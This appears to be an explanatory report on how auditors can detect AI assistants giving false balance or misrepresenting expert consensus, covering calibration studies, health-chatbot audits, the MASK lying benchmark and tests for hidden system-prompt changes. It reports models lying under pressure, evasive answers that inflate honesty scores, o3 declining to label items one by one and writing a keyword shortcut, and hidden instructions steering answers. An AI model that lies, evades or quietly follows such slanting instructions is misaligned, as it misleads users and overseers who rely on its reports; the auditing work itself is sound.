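The share of experts who accept a claim can be far above or far below the probability that it is true, depending on how they reached their views. So the widely quoted figure that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet does not imply that an assistant should give the claim a 97% probability.

Suppose a claim starts at even odds and 97 of 100 specialists accept it because of one study, of a kind that gives the right answer 80% of the time. The other three always reject what such studies conclude. The 97 would have accepted the study's result either way, so their agreement adds no further evidence, and the probability that the claim is true is 80%. A second, independent study of the same quality that also supported the claim would raise the odds from 4:1 to 16:1, or a probability of about 94%, but the specialists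 would still be split 97 to 3.

Suppose that each of the 100 specialists investigates independently, using a method that is right only 60% of the time. Each one who accepts the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each one who rejects it divides them by 1.5. A vote of 97 to 3 then gives odds of 1.5⁹⁴, more than ten thousand trillion to one.

Real experts fall in between, because they read the same journals but also do their own work. The number of independent lines of evidence matters more than the number of experts. Many such lines support human-caused warming, and the IPCC's 2021 report called the human influence "unequivocal", which is stronger than 97%. The survey figure is still useful for checking statements about the experts themselves. An assistant would be wrong to say "scientists are divided" when nearly all climate scientists agree.

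### Models and the IPCC's labels

IPCC authors often put the confidence level in brackets at the end of a sentence, so researchers can turn thousands of these sentences into test questions. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *CLIMATEX*, used software to collect 8,094 of them from the three main volumes of the IPCC's sixth assessment, and kept 300 as a test set. They removed the labels and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high. ("Very low" rarely appears in the final reports.)

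GPT-4 chose the right label for 44.3% of the test sentences, or 47.0% after seeing four solved examples. Three people with a college education but no climate expertise scored about 36%. GPT-3.5 separated the levels about twice as well in the volume published before its training data ended as in the two later ones. It may have memorized parts of the report, but the volumes also cover different subjects, which could explain the difference.

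Two years later, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, repeated the test with newer models.

| Who or what chose the labels | Correct |
|---|---|
| Three non-experts | 36.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.7% |
| OpenAI o3, using a word-matching program it wrote | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa, a small model trained on the other IPCC sentences | 53.7% |
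| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

The best score without search or special training had barely moved since 2023. The models might still have been poor at judging evidence, or one sentence might seldom contain enough information to tell "medium" from "high". Lacombe and colleagues didn't test any specialists, so nobody knows what a climate scientist would score, but they suspect that even specialists might do badly.

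Some labels can also be guessed from the wording of the sentences. When o3 received all 300 at once, it declined to label them individually and, after repeated requests, wrote a short program. The program assigned "high" to sentences with phrases such as "very likely" and "medium" to those with words such as "suggest". It used no information about the climate but did better than the three people.

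Most of the models overrated the "low" and "medium" sentences, partly because of how the scale works. No model can rate a sentence below "low", so every mistake about a "low" sentence counts as overconfidence. If the levels run from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high", random guesses average 1.5, which overrates "low" sentences by one and a half levels and "medium" ones by half a level. The average error over the whole test is better evidence of overconfidence. It was positive for almost every model, at 0.28 of a level for GPT-4o but only 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An auditor looking for false balance would count how often a model underrates "very high" sentences.

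### Longer reasoning and web search

Lacombe and colleagues also varied how much reasoning Gemini 2.5 Flash could write before it answered, from none to 24,576 tokens. Its accuracy on the IPCC sentences was 41.7% with no reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a small amount, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. Its accuracy on IARC's classifications fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as it began to reason. The model also became more overconfident, with its average rating of the IPCC sentences rising from 6% too high with no reasoning to 21.3% too high at 384 tokens.

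Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning consistently harms calibration. That seems too strong for results from one model whose accuracy fell and then recovered. With 300 sentences, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of more than five percentage points, so the early rise to 45.0% could be chance. The growth in overconfidence is more worrying, particularly because it appeared on both datasets. But Google has since replaced all the Gemini models in the test, and the result may not hold for their successors.

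Web search had a much larger effect, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48.7% to 89.3% and the Flash version from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues attribute this to better access to evidence. A simpler explanation is that a search could find the answer itself, because the test sentences come from public documents that print the correct label immediately after each one. The study reports no test with the IPCC's own text blocked, which would have distinguished between the two explanations.

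An assistant serves users well if it looks up and reports the IPCC's rating when they ask how sure scientists are about a claim. But the 89.3% doesn't show that the model can weigh evidence, or that it would do as well on a subject with no published ratings. To test that, researchers would have to block the model's access to the reports and all copies of them, or use a finished but unpublished assessment.

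### Newer tests on graded claims

Koneru and colleagues tested 19 small and medium-sized open models on 770 claims from the National Climate Assessment. Given only the claim, Mistral 7B chose the right confidence level 52.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 31.8%. But 53.9% of the claims are labeled "high", so a program that always answered "high" would have beaten both. The smallest model, a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, scored 54.2%, probably because it almost always answered "high".

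Accuracy also treats every mistake as equally bad, although calling a "very high" claim "high" is much less serious than calling it "low". Koneru and colleagues therefore also used the ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to ordered levels. For four levels numbered from 1 (very high) to 4 (low), it is

RPS = Σ (Pₖ − Yₖ)², summed over k = 1, 2 and 3.

Here Pₖ is the total probability the model gives to levels 1 to k, and Yₖ is 1 if the correct level is among them and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the correct label is "very high", a model that puts all its probability on "high" scores 1, and one that puts it all on "low" scores 3. A model that splits its probability equally between "very high" and "high" scores 0.25.

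The score also gives a fairer minimum standard than random guessing. A program that gave every claim the same four probabilities, each equal to how common that label is, would score about 0.37 on these 770 claims. A model has to score lower than that to show it can tell better-supported claims from weaker ones.

Models appeared to do worse on medical claims. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open models to grade the evidence for medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. The models that gave usable answers had a median accuracy of 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. Always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%.

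However, this is weak evidence that the models misjudge expert opinion. About 96% of the graded claims came from an automatically maintained database of clinical trials, and Tayebi Arasteh graded them by how each trial's risk-of-bias score ranked against the others. A model given only the trial's finding is unlikely to infer that ranking. Claims graded by an expert panel make up only a small part of the collection.

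A model may also have the right probability but choose the wrong word for it. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of 100 probabilities like those a statistical forecast might produce. The models had to describe the likelihood using the IPCC's seven terms, and then describe how certain the forecast was. They usually made the same choice when given the same numbers again. But the order of their words often contradicted the order of the numbers, as when a model calls one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely". They did considerably worse on certainty than on likelihood, and supplying the correct summary figures didn't solve the problem. An assistant could therefore misstate an IPCC finding simply because it translates numbers into words badly.

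### Experts rating whole answers

Most users ask for an explanation rather than a label, so some researchers have specialists read complete answers. In February 2025, a team asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 health questions each. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts in each field rated the answers. *BMJ Open* published the audit in April 2026.

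The experts rated an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm, without professional guidance. They also paid particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* that 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly). This figure doesn't measure how often false balance occurred, because an answer could also be problematic if it was inaccurate or incomplete.

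HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice* describes what the researchers meant by false balance. When asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, chatbots often said that these were unproven but then suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets. Some directed users to clinics that offered them. The word "unproven" is accurate, but it does little to offset a list of treatments and places to get them. In Koehler's experiments, opposing comments changed people's impressions even when the true percentages were on the same screen, which suggests that the experts were right to judge the whole answer. Still, the question had asked for alternatives, so a list of them is a natural response.

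Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, far more than closed questions, which often had one correct answer. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Their tone was confident throughout, with few caveats, so an auditor who counted hedging words would have missed much of what the experts objected to.

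The researchers designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated how common bad answers are in ordinary use. Tiller, one of the researchers, told NBC News that real users do ask such questions, because someone who already believes in raw milk will search in those terms. That is a fair defence of including the questions, but it doesn't establish what share of real conversations they represent.

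The companies have also replaced the models in the audit. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested newer ones, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, and none met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice. These results may reflect better models, but wrist injuries also attract much less misinformation than cancer cures, so the two studies can't establish a trend.

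A rating scheme can reward false balance. *Unfolding the Interdisciplinary Complexities of Climate Science* (2026) used a scale that gives an answer 0 if it uses definite language and doesn't mention uncertainty, 1 if it mentions uncertainty in passing, and 2 if it builds uncertainty into the analysis. This makes sense for questions about future policy, but an assistant that said humans are "definitely" warming the climate would score 0 and could raise its score by adding doubt. A developer who trained a model to score well on this scale could unintentionally teach it false balance.

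### When experts err, differ or change their minds

Experts can be wrong, as doctors were about the cause of ulcers. The collection that Tayebi Arasteh used includes 395 once-standard medical practices that randomized trials later overturned. Expert panels' conclusions can also be out of date. The IPCC publishes its main assessments years apart, so an assistant's answer based on newer research could contradict the latest report and be right.

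Treating the answers of two or three available experts as the truth is also risky, especially when the questions fall outside their speciality. In *EconCausal* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, three economists answered ten questions on each of several tasks. On one task they got 23.3% right, compared with 50.3% for commercial models. The sample is tiny and the questions may not have matched the economists' specialities, so this doesn't show that models are better at economics.

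The result can also depend on which experts an auditor chooses. In March 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. That November, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. IARC used only publicly available research, including studies of commercial weedkillers, while the European agency assessed the active ingredient alone and also considered manufacturers' unpublished studies. If a garden centre's AI assistant says that glyphosate probably doesn't cause cancer, an auditor will mark the answer wrong if they rely on IARC but right if they rely on the European agency.

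A later study does not always end such a dispute either. *INDRA* (2026), a paper about an AI tool for searching company archives, describes a court exhibit that contrasts IARC's classification with a 2018 analysis of a large group of pesticide users, which found no link. People suing the manufacturer, Monsanto, argued that the study was not sensitive enough to detect a real effect.

Expert agreement can also turn into dispute. Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance. From 1957, physicists had a very successful theory that explained this by vibrations of the material binding electrons into pairs. Then, in 1986, researchers discovered that some copper oxides superconduct at much higher temperatures, and physicists have argued about the mechanism in these materials ever since. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026), which used language models to trace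 the debate through the literature, reports that the vibration theory dominated early on but gave way to a fragmented and contested set of hypotheses. An assistant that says "physicists disagree about the mechanism" is right about copper oxides, but the same answer would be false balance if the question were about lead, an ordinary superconductor.

An auditor can deal with part of this problem by recording when the experts made their assessment and when the model's training data ended, then judging the answer by what specialists knew when the data ended. A model that repeats a medical recommendation withdrawn after that point is out of date, which is a different fault from false balance. The training date matters less if the assistant can search the web, because a search could have found the withdrawal.

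Another reply is to score against a range instead of a single expert view. If expert estimates run from a to b, the gap for a stated probability q is

gap = max(0, a − q, q − b).

The IPCC uses "very likely" for claims with a probability of 90% to 100%. An assistant that says 93% is within that range, and one that says 68% is 22 points too low. The same rule applies to false certainty, so if experts put a claim between 40% and 70%, an assistant that says 95% is 25 points too high.

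A range of expert answers is only as reliable as the sample of experts behind it. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), specialists in the environmental impact of products rated models' answers, but few answers had more than one or two reviews, too few to measure reliably how much the reviewers agreed. More reviewers would help. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a study of research on microbes and cancer, models' long answers overlapped with those of three experts about as much as the experts' answers overlapped with one another. If experts differ greatly, though, even a mediocre answer can pass this test.

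For glyphosate, almost any hedged answer would fall within a range that covers both agencies' conclusions, so the auditor could not use that range to tell whether a garden centre had inserted the hedging. The auditor could still catch an assistant that called the weedkiller "proven safe". The auditor could also check how the assistant describes the dispute, because it is true that the European agency and IARC reached different conclusions, whichever of them is right about cancer.

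### What a gap from expert opinion shows

Suppose the supplement shop's assistant gives a 50% probability that the measles vaccine causes autism. Any serious panel of experts would reject this answer, and the evidence against the link was available long before the model was trained, so outdated training data can't explain it. The auditor can therefore conclude that the answer misrepresents the evidence. On glyphosate or the minimum wage, an equally large gap between the assistant and the panel might be due more to the auditor's choice of experts.

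You can't tell from a gap alone, even a clear one, what caused it. The shop's system prompt could have produced the 50%, but so could the developer's training, poor sources in the training data or a misleading page that the assistant found online. The user can cause a gap too. When Koneru and colleagues added a claim that researchers disagreed with the correct label, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 52.9% to 4.3%, although no operator had told it to change its answers.

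The *BMJ Open* audit has the same limitation. It tested public chatbots, so its ratings reflect each model together with its company's instructions and settings. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how deployment affects models' responses to pseudo-science, tested some models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both on their public websites and through the developer interface. A difference between the two would suggest that the deployment affected the answers, but the cause could be a search tool or another setting rather than an instruction.

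A match with expert opinion doesn't rule out an instruction either. In the experiment described in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers used the system prompt to instruct GPT-4.1 to persuade people to adopt "the consensus view held by academic economists". An auditor who compared its answers with a survey of economists might find no gap, even though the researchers had told the model which side to take.

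## Experiments that add or remove an instruction

An auditor who can edit the system prompt can test directly whether an instruction changed an answer. In the supplement shop's case, the auditor asks the same questions with and without the line "present both sides of any health question", keeping the rest of the prompt, the model version, the search tools and the wording of the questions the same. The auditor asks each question in a new conversation, because earlier answers can influence later ones, and words it without hinting at the user's opinion, because such hints can also shift an answer.

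Deleting the whole system prompt would be a worse test. The shop's prompt probably also sets a friendly tone, limits answer length and lists the products in stock, and any of these could affect how certain the assistant sounds. Even deleting one line makes the prompt shorter, so a careful auditor also tries replacing the line with an irrelevant one of about the same length.

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) used this design to study assistants that answer from retrieved documents. Two of its four settings added the same instruction at the same place in the prompt, and the other two left it out. The instruction did not affect which documents the model received. It warned that the documents might favour one side and told the model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally, and to reflect the disagreement in its answer if the question was genuinely contested.

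The comparison needs many answers from each version. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, point out that two outputs may differ because the model's answers vary at random. Suppose the shop's assistant says "experts disagree" in 2 of 20 answers without the instruction and 6 of 20 with it. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. With 10 of 100 and 30 of 100, the probability would be less than one in a thousand.

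### The two-part test

An instruction has inserted false balance only if it changed the answer and the change moved the answer away from the benchmark of evidence. Let p₀ be the average stated probability without the instruction, p₁ the average with it, and b the benchmark. The instruction's effect is p₁ − p₀, and the damage it does is

|p₁ − b| − |p₀ − b|.

A positive result means the instruction made the answer worse. If the benchmark is a range of expert estimates, the auditor uses the distance from the range instead. The invented cases below show why both parts are necessary.

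| Case | Without the instruction | With it | Expert range | Distance from the range, without and with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled claim, "present both sides" | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.95–1 | 0 and 0.25 | Inserted false balance |
| Settled claim, model already doubtful | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95–1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | Wrong, but the instruction didn't cause it |
| Open claim, overconfident model told to mention disagreement | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.40–0.70 | 0.25 and 0 | The instruction helped |
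| Open claim, "never hedge" | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.40–0.70 | 0 and 0.20 | Inserted false certainty |

An auditor who checked only whether the instruction changed the answer would wrongly blame the operator in the third case, where the instruction improved the answer. An auditor who only compared the final answer with expert opinion would wrongly blame the operator in the second case, where the doubt came from the model.

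The test works even if the baseline is wrong. If the probability in the model's answer is 0.85 without the instruction and 0.70 with it, the operator's instruction accounts for 15 points of the error and the model itself for the rest. But the benchmark must be precise enough to show which answer is more accurate. Two respected agencies reached different conclusions on the safety of glyphosate, so an auditor might be able to show that an instruction changed the answer on that question, but not whether it made the answer worse.

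### A control topic

An instruction can make an assistant slightly more cautious about everything. To separate this general effect from the effect on the topic the instruction covers, the auditor also tests an equally settled topic that it does not cover. This is a difference-in-differences design, which economists often use to study the effects of laws.

Suppose the average stated probability for well-supported claims about vaccines and autism falls from 0.96 to 0.70 when the auditor adds the shop's instruction. For claims about the human causes of global warming, which are not health questions, it falls from 0.95 to 0.93. The topic-specific effect is

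(0.70 − 0.96) − (0.93 − 0.95) = −0.26 + 0.02 = −0.24.

Of the 26-point fall on vaccines, 2 points are therefore a general loss of confidence and 24 are specific to the topic. This assumes that without special treatment of health, confidence in vaccine claims would have fallen as much as confidence in climate claims did.

That assumption is safer when both topics start at about the same probability. Suppose an instruction halves the odds of every claim. A claim at 0.96 falls to about 0.92, while one at 0.70 falls to 0.54. Relative to the second claim as a control, the instruction would appear to have raised confidence in the first by 12 points, even though it halved the odds of both. Measuring the change in odds avoids this error. In decibans, the logarithmic unit of evidence, the vaccine claims fell by 10.1 and the climate claims by 1.6, so the topic-specific effect is −8.6 after rounding.

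The margin of error depends mostly on the number of different claims. With 40 claims per topic, and changes that typically vary by 0.10 from claim to claim, the 95% interval around −0.24 would run from about −0.28 to −0.20.

A difference-in-differences near zero doesn't rule out false balance inserted by the operator. If the shop had written "present both sides of every question", confidence in the climate claims might have fallen to 0.70 too. The difference-in-differences would then be about zero even though the assistant was giving false balance on two topics. The two-part test therefore uses the full 26-point fall on vaccines. The −0.24 measures only how much more the instruction affected vaccines than other settled subjects.

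### An open question as the third arm

Testing only settled topics can make a bad instruction look good. A developer who discovers false balance might respond by telling the assistant to be decisive, and its answers about vaccines would improve. The auditor adds an open question to find out whether that instruction also removes justified doubt. In the table, specialists' estimates for the open health claim range from 0.40 to 0.65. All the numbers are again invented.

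| Instruction | Vaccines and autism (settled) | Climate (settled) | Open health claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| "Present both sides of any health question" | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| "Never hedge" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| "Say how strong the evidence is" | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The instruction to present both sides barely affects the open claim, which was already close to 50%. "Never hedge" looks excellent in the first two columns but fails in the third. A good uncertainty instruction keeps settled claims near certainty and open claims in doubt, as the last instruction does.

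The instruction in *Factual Yet One-Sided* would be interesting to test this way. Its advice to reflect disagreement on genuinely contested questions suits the open claim. But it also includes a requirement to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. This might lower the model's confidence in the settled claims if it interprets "equally" as giving both sides the same weight rather than judging them by the same standards.

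Human specialists have also concluded that one standard won't fit every question. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), experts developing a test of neutrality settled on a flowchart that sorts prompts into types, such as purely factual questions, questions about what ought to happen, and requests to argue for a position, and applies a different standard to each. The flowchart also covers false equivalence between claims with strong and weak evidence. The paper doesn't claim that its definitions are the only or best ones.

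### Beliefs and statements under pressure

The largest published experiments of this general kind concern lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what models state under pressure with what they state without it. It contains 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate the answer. In some examples, a system prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else, which is close to what a dishonest operator might do.

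The researchers also asked about the proposition neutrally three times, under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." For yes-or-no propositions, they added two indirect questions. If the answers were consistent, they counted them as the model's belief. A second model identified which answer to the proposition each response gave, and a program compared the statement made under pressure with the belief. A contradiction counted as a lie, whether or not the belief was true. The researchers measured accuracy separately, by checking whether the belief matched the facts.

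| Model | Stated its belief | Lied | Evasive or no clear belief | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 71.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |

Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computing used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), but the honesty score fell (−0.60). Part of that fall comes from the scoring, because a small model with no consistent belief has nothing to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out such cases, the link between size and lying weakened.

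Testing each pressure prompt only once understated how many prompts could lead a model to lie. When the researchers repeated each prompt ten times and counted it if any answer was a lie, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 26.6% to 42.1% and GPT-4o's from 44.5% to 63.0%.

Two checks supported the measurements reasonably well. Human labels for 150 examples matched the automatic results 86.4% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, outside the pressured role, whether it had lied, and its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time.

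Adding an instruction to respond in an honest and truthful way also raised the honesty scores of two older models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, by 12.2 and 8.8 points respectively. So a line in the system prompt can make a model more likely to state what it believes, as well as less likely, though in this case both models still lied often.

All these models are now old. The best scores on the data company Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard are about 96%.

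### Why hedged answers raise the score

The MASK score is 1 minus the share of lies, so evasive answers count the same as honest ones, and a model can score high without usually stating its belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B scored almost the same, 73.4% and 72.0%, but Claude stated its belief more than twice as often. Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the score, and reports that roughly 25–35% of answers across models are evasive or lack a clear belief.

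MASK counts phrases such as "some people say" as taking no clear position. If the shop's assistant believes that the vaccine does not cause autism but tells a customer that experts disagree, MASK would record an evasion rather than a lie. An operator could give a model a perfect score by making it answer every question that way. Training a model to lower its lie rate could also make it more evasive. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) uses MASK to measure deception and reports that honesty training reduced it, but the lie rate alone cannot show whether the model stated its beliefs more often or dodged more questions.

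An auditor could partly address this by making the proposition about experts, for example "Most specialists think that the vaccine does not cause autism." If the model agrees when asked neutrally but tells the shop's customers that specialists are evenly split, the two answers contradict each other. This test would still miss the vaguer "some experts disagree", which is compatible with the proposition. It would be simpler to report evasive answers separately and compare their share with and without the operator's instruction.

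Focusing on one proposition also makes MASK undercount deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found that models responding to MASK's scenarios often lied about something else or deceived in another way. The paper describes this as less serious for comparing models, because differences between them will probably still show. But an instruction to sound balanced may turn lies into evasions, which MASK would record as an improvement.

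By contrast, *AgentDecept* (2026), a newer test of AI agents that use tools, counts equivocation as deception if it materially misleads the user. It does not treat politeness, brevity or genuine uncertainty as sufficient evidence of deception. Its judges can consult a record of what the agent did. Factual questions have no such record, so the auditor needs the baseline answer to tell equivocation from genuine uncertainty.

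MASK wouldn't suit the open-question arm either, because Ren and colleagues excluded subjective or widely debated topics. They also excluded prompts claiming that "new evidence suggests" something, since such prompts might reasonably change what a model believes. The pressured and neutral prompts differ in many ways, so the benchmark measures the effect of a whole scenario rather than of one line in a system prompt.

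### Detecting a changed instruction from the answers

Someone who cannot see the system prompt may still be able to tell that it has changed. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a method that Levin and co-authors had developed to detect unauthorised copying of system prompts. It requires only two batches of answers to the same questions, one collected earlier and one later:

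1. Choose a topic and write several open-ended questions about it. Kröger and Barkett used five per experiment, which GPT-4o wrote for them.
2. Ask each question k times for each batch.
3. Turn every answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. Average the embeddings in each batch, giving μ₁ and μ₂, and calculate their cosine similarity, s = (μ₁·μ₂)/(|μ₁||μ₂|). It is 1 when the two averages point in exactly the same direction and lower the more their directions differ.
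5. For each question, mix the answers from both batches and deal them at random into two new groups of k. Recalculate the similarity, and repeat many times.
6. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose similarity is as low as the real one or lower. If it is below 0.05, conclude that something changed.

The shuffling shows how different two batches would be if the date made no difference. For example, if the real similarity is 0.90 and only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give a similarity that low, the p-value is 0.003. Shuffling within each question keeps the mix of questions the same in both groups, so a difference between questions can't be mistaken for a difference between dates.

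Kröger and Barkett simulated a company's prompt change by adding text to the prompt for the later batch. They left the prompt unchanged in some pairs to check for false alarms. In the first experiment, they gave the assistant one of twenty religious or non-religious worldviews. In the second, they told it to be sympathetic to a conspiracy theory or political controversy but not to say so, and asked it only general political questions. The table combines the results of both experiments for GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

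| Experiment | Changed prompts detected | False alarms on unchanged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Worldview added | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Hidden sympathy for a conspiracy theory or controversy | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Grok 4's real prompt, edited | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The last experiment used the long system prompt that xAI publishes for Grok 4, with parts rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The test made no errors, which suggests that it also works when only a few lines of a long prompt are biased. However, all 37 detections involved the same edit, so they show only that the test catches that edit reliably. Thirteen unchanged pairs are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a test that was wrong on 20% of unchanged pairs would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 13 right.

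### Any change can trigger the alarm

The permutation test detects a shift in the answers, regardless of its direction or whether it makes them better or worse. An operator would trigger the test by either adding or removing an instruction to present both sides, and might also trigger it by asking for shorter sentences. Levin and co-authors found that even typing errors in the system prompt could produce detectable shifts. Kröger and Barkett list this as a limitation of their own method.

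The high detection rates are harder to interpret because the unchanged pairs used identical prompts, so the experiments didn't measure how often the test would flag a harmless addition. The test may have detected the hidden sympathy for a conspiracy theory in answers about education and inequality, or only the effect of a longer and stranger prompt. Pairs whose prompts differed by an irrelevant sentence would have helped to distinguish the two.

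The questions were also mostly about values, such as what role government should play in reducing inequality. An instruction that makes an assistant express more doubt about vaccines may well change its wording enough for the test to detect, but Kröger and Barkett did not try this.

After an alarm, the auditor still has to find out what changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares the answers of two versions of a model, proposes descriptions of how they differ, and checks with blinded tests whether each description also distinguishes their answers to new prompts. The auditor can then compare the answers with expert opinion if a description that passes is "presents fringe health claims alongside the evidence", but probably doesn't need to if it is "uses more bullet points".

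The permutation test also requires a baseline from before the change. If the shop's assistant had the instruction from its first day, every batch will include the instruction's effect, and the test won't detect it. Weekly checks at a 5% threshold would produce two or three false alarms a year for each topic.

### When the prompt is hidden

A customer or journalist usually can't remove a line from an assistant's system prompt, but may be able to compare the assistant with the model behind it. Many companies sell access to their models through a developer interface (API), which lets customers write their own system prompt or leave it out. If the product hedges about vaccines and the API version doesn't, the product's system prompt is a likely cause.

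Products and APIs differ even on ordinary questions, though. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the chatbot interface and the API. They used new accounts with personalisation turned off, disabled search where they could, and submitted each pair of questions within seconds. Across nine benchmarks, the systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API and answered slightly more consistently, but the gap in scores varied widely. On a test of sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API, while GPT-5.3 Instant did 3 points worse.

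The researchers then added system prompts that people had circulated online as the companies' own. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the product's, but the average gap in scores, ignoring direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points for the five models they could test. The result shows that copying a leaked prompt into the API may not reproduce the product. It doesn't prove that the real prompts have no effect, because the circulated ones may have been incomplete or out of date.

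The gap between the API and the chat product can reverse from one model to the next. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) measured harmful and helpful behaviour in conversations about delusions. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and it referred users to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. With GPT-5 the difference was much smaller, and the chat version did worse.

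An outsider may also not know which company's model a supplement shop uses. Even for the AI companies' own chatbots, Wang and colleagues could only match each product to the closest documented API version.

### Search results, filters and updates

The consumer product and the API may also draw on different sources. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping advice, found that ChatGPT's website relied mainly on editorial and review sites, whereas its API drew more on manufacturers and brands. According to the paper, this difference can't be attributed to the access route alone, because the model settings and other components also differed. If the shop's assistant searches pages written by supplement makers, it could sound doubtful about vaccines without being instructed to.

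Different sources don't always lead to different conclusions. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) told a small Llama model to write a passage supporting a claim, refuting it or giving a balanced view, and used each passage to search for evidence. A later step, the same in every version, judged the claim from that evidence. About half the evidence differed between versions, but across 500 claims the share of each verdict changed by no more than 4 percentage points. Some verdicts could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out in these totals, and in one example the verdict did change with the instruction. An auditor should therefore record both the sources and the answer for each claim.

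Refusals affected 94 of the 500 claims when the model had to support them and 2 when it had to refute them. Refusals and content filters can distort an audit of balance by removing one side's arguments from the sample. The filters may also depend on who hosts the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default, while OpenAI's own API does not.

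Comparing the same product on two dates avoids the differences between product and API, but the company may have replaced the model between the two dates. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model providers, seven of which also run a chatbot. None of the seven disclosed which dated version of a model the chatbot was using. API names can be just as misleading. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Eight of the nine providers published release notes, but only four documented changes in behaviour by version.

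An outside auditor can reduce these problems with the same difference-in-differences design. The auditor picks a fixed, dated API version, where one exists, and measures how far the product's answers differ from that version's on vaccines and on, say, 20 equally settled control topics. If nothing is special about vaccines, they have about a 5% chance of showing the largest of the 21 gaps. Repeating the comparison on several dates would show whether the gap appeared suddenly. An unusually large gap for vaccines would still be evidence of special treatment rather than of an instruction, because a search tool or filter could also single them out.

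The auditor also needs permission to run such tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that banned benchmarking or restricted competitive use in ways that might discourage benchmarking. They propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith and in the public interest. Such protection would make outside comparisons safer to run, but only someone with access to the shop's system prompt could delete the suspect line and ask the question again.

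## Other causes of unwarranted hedging

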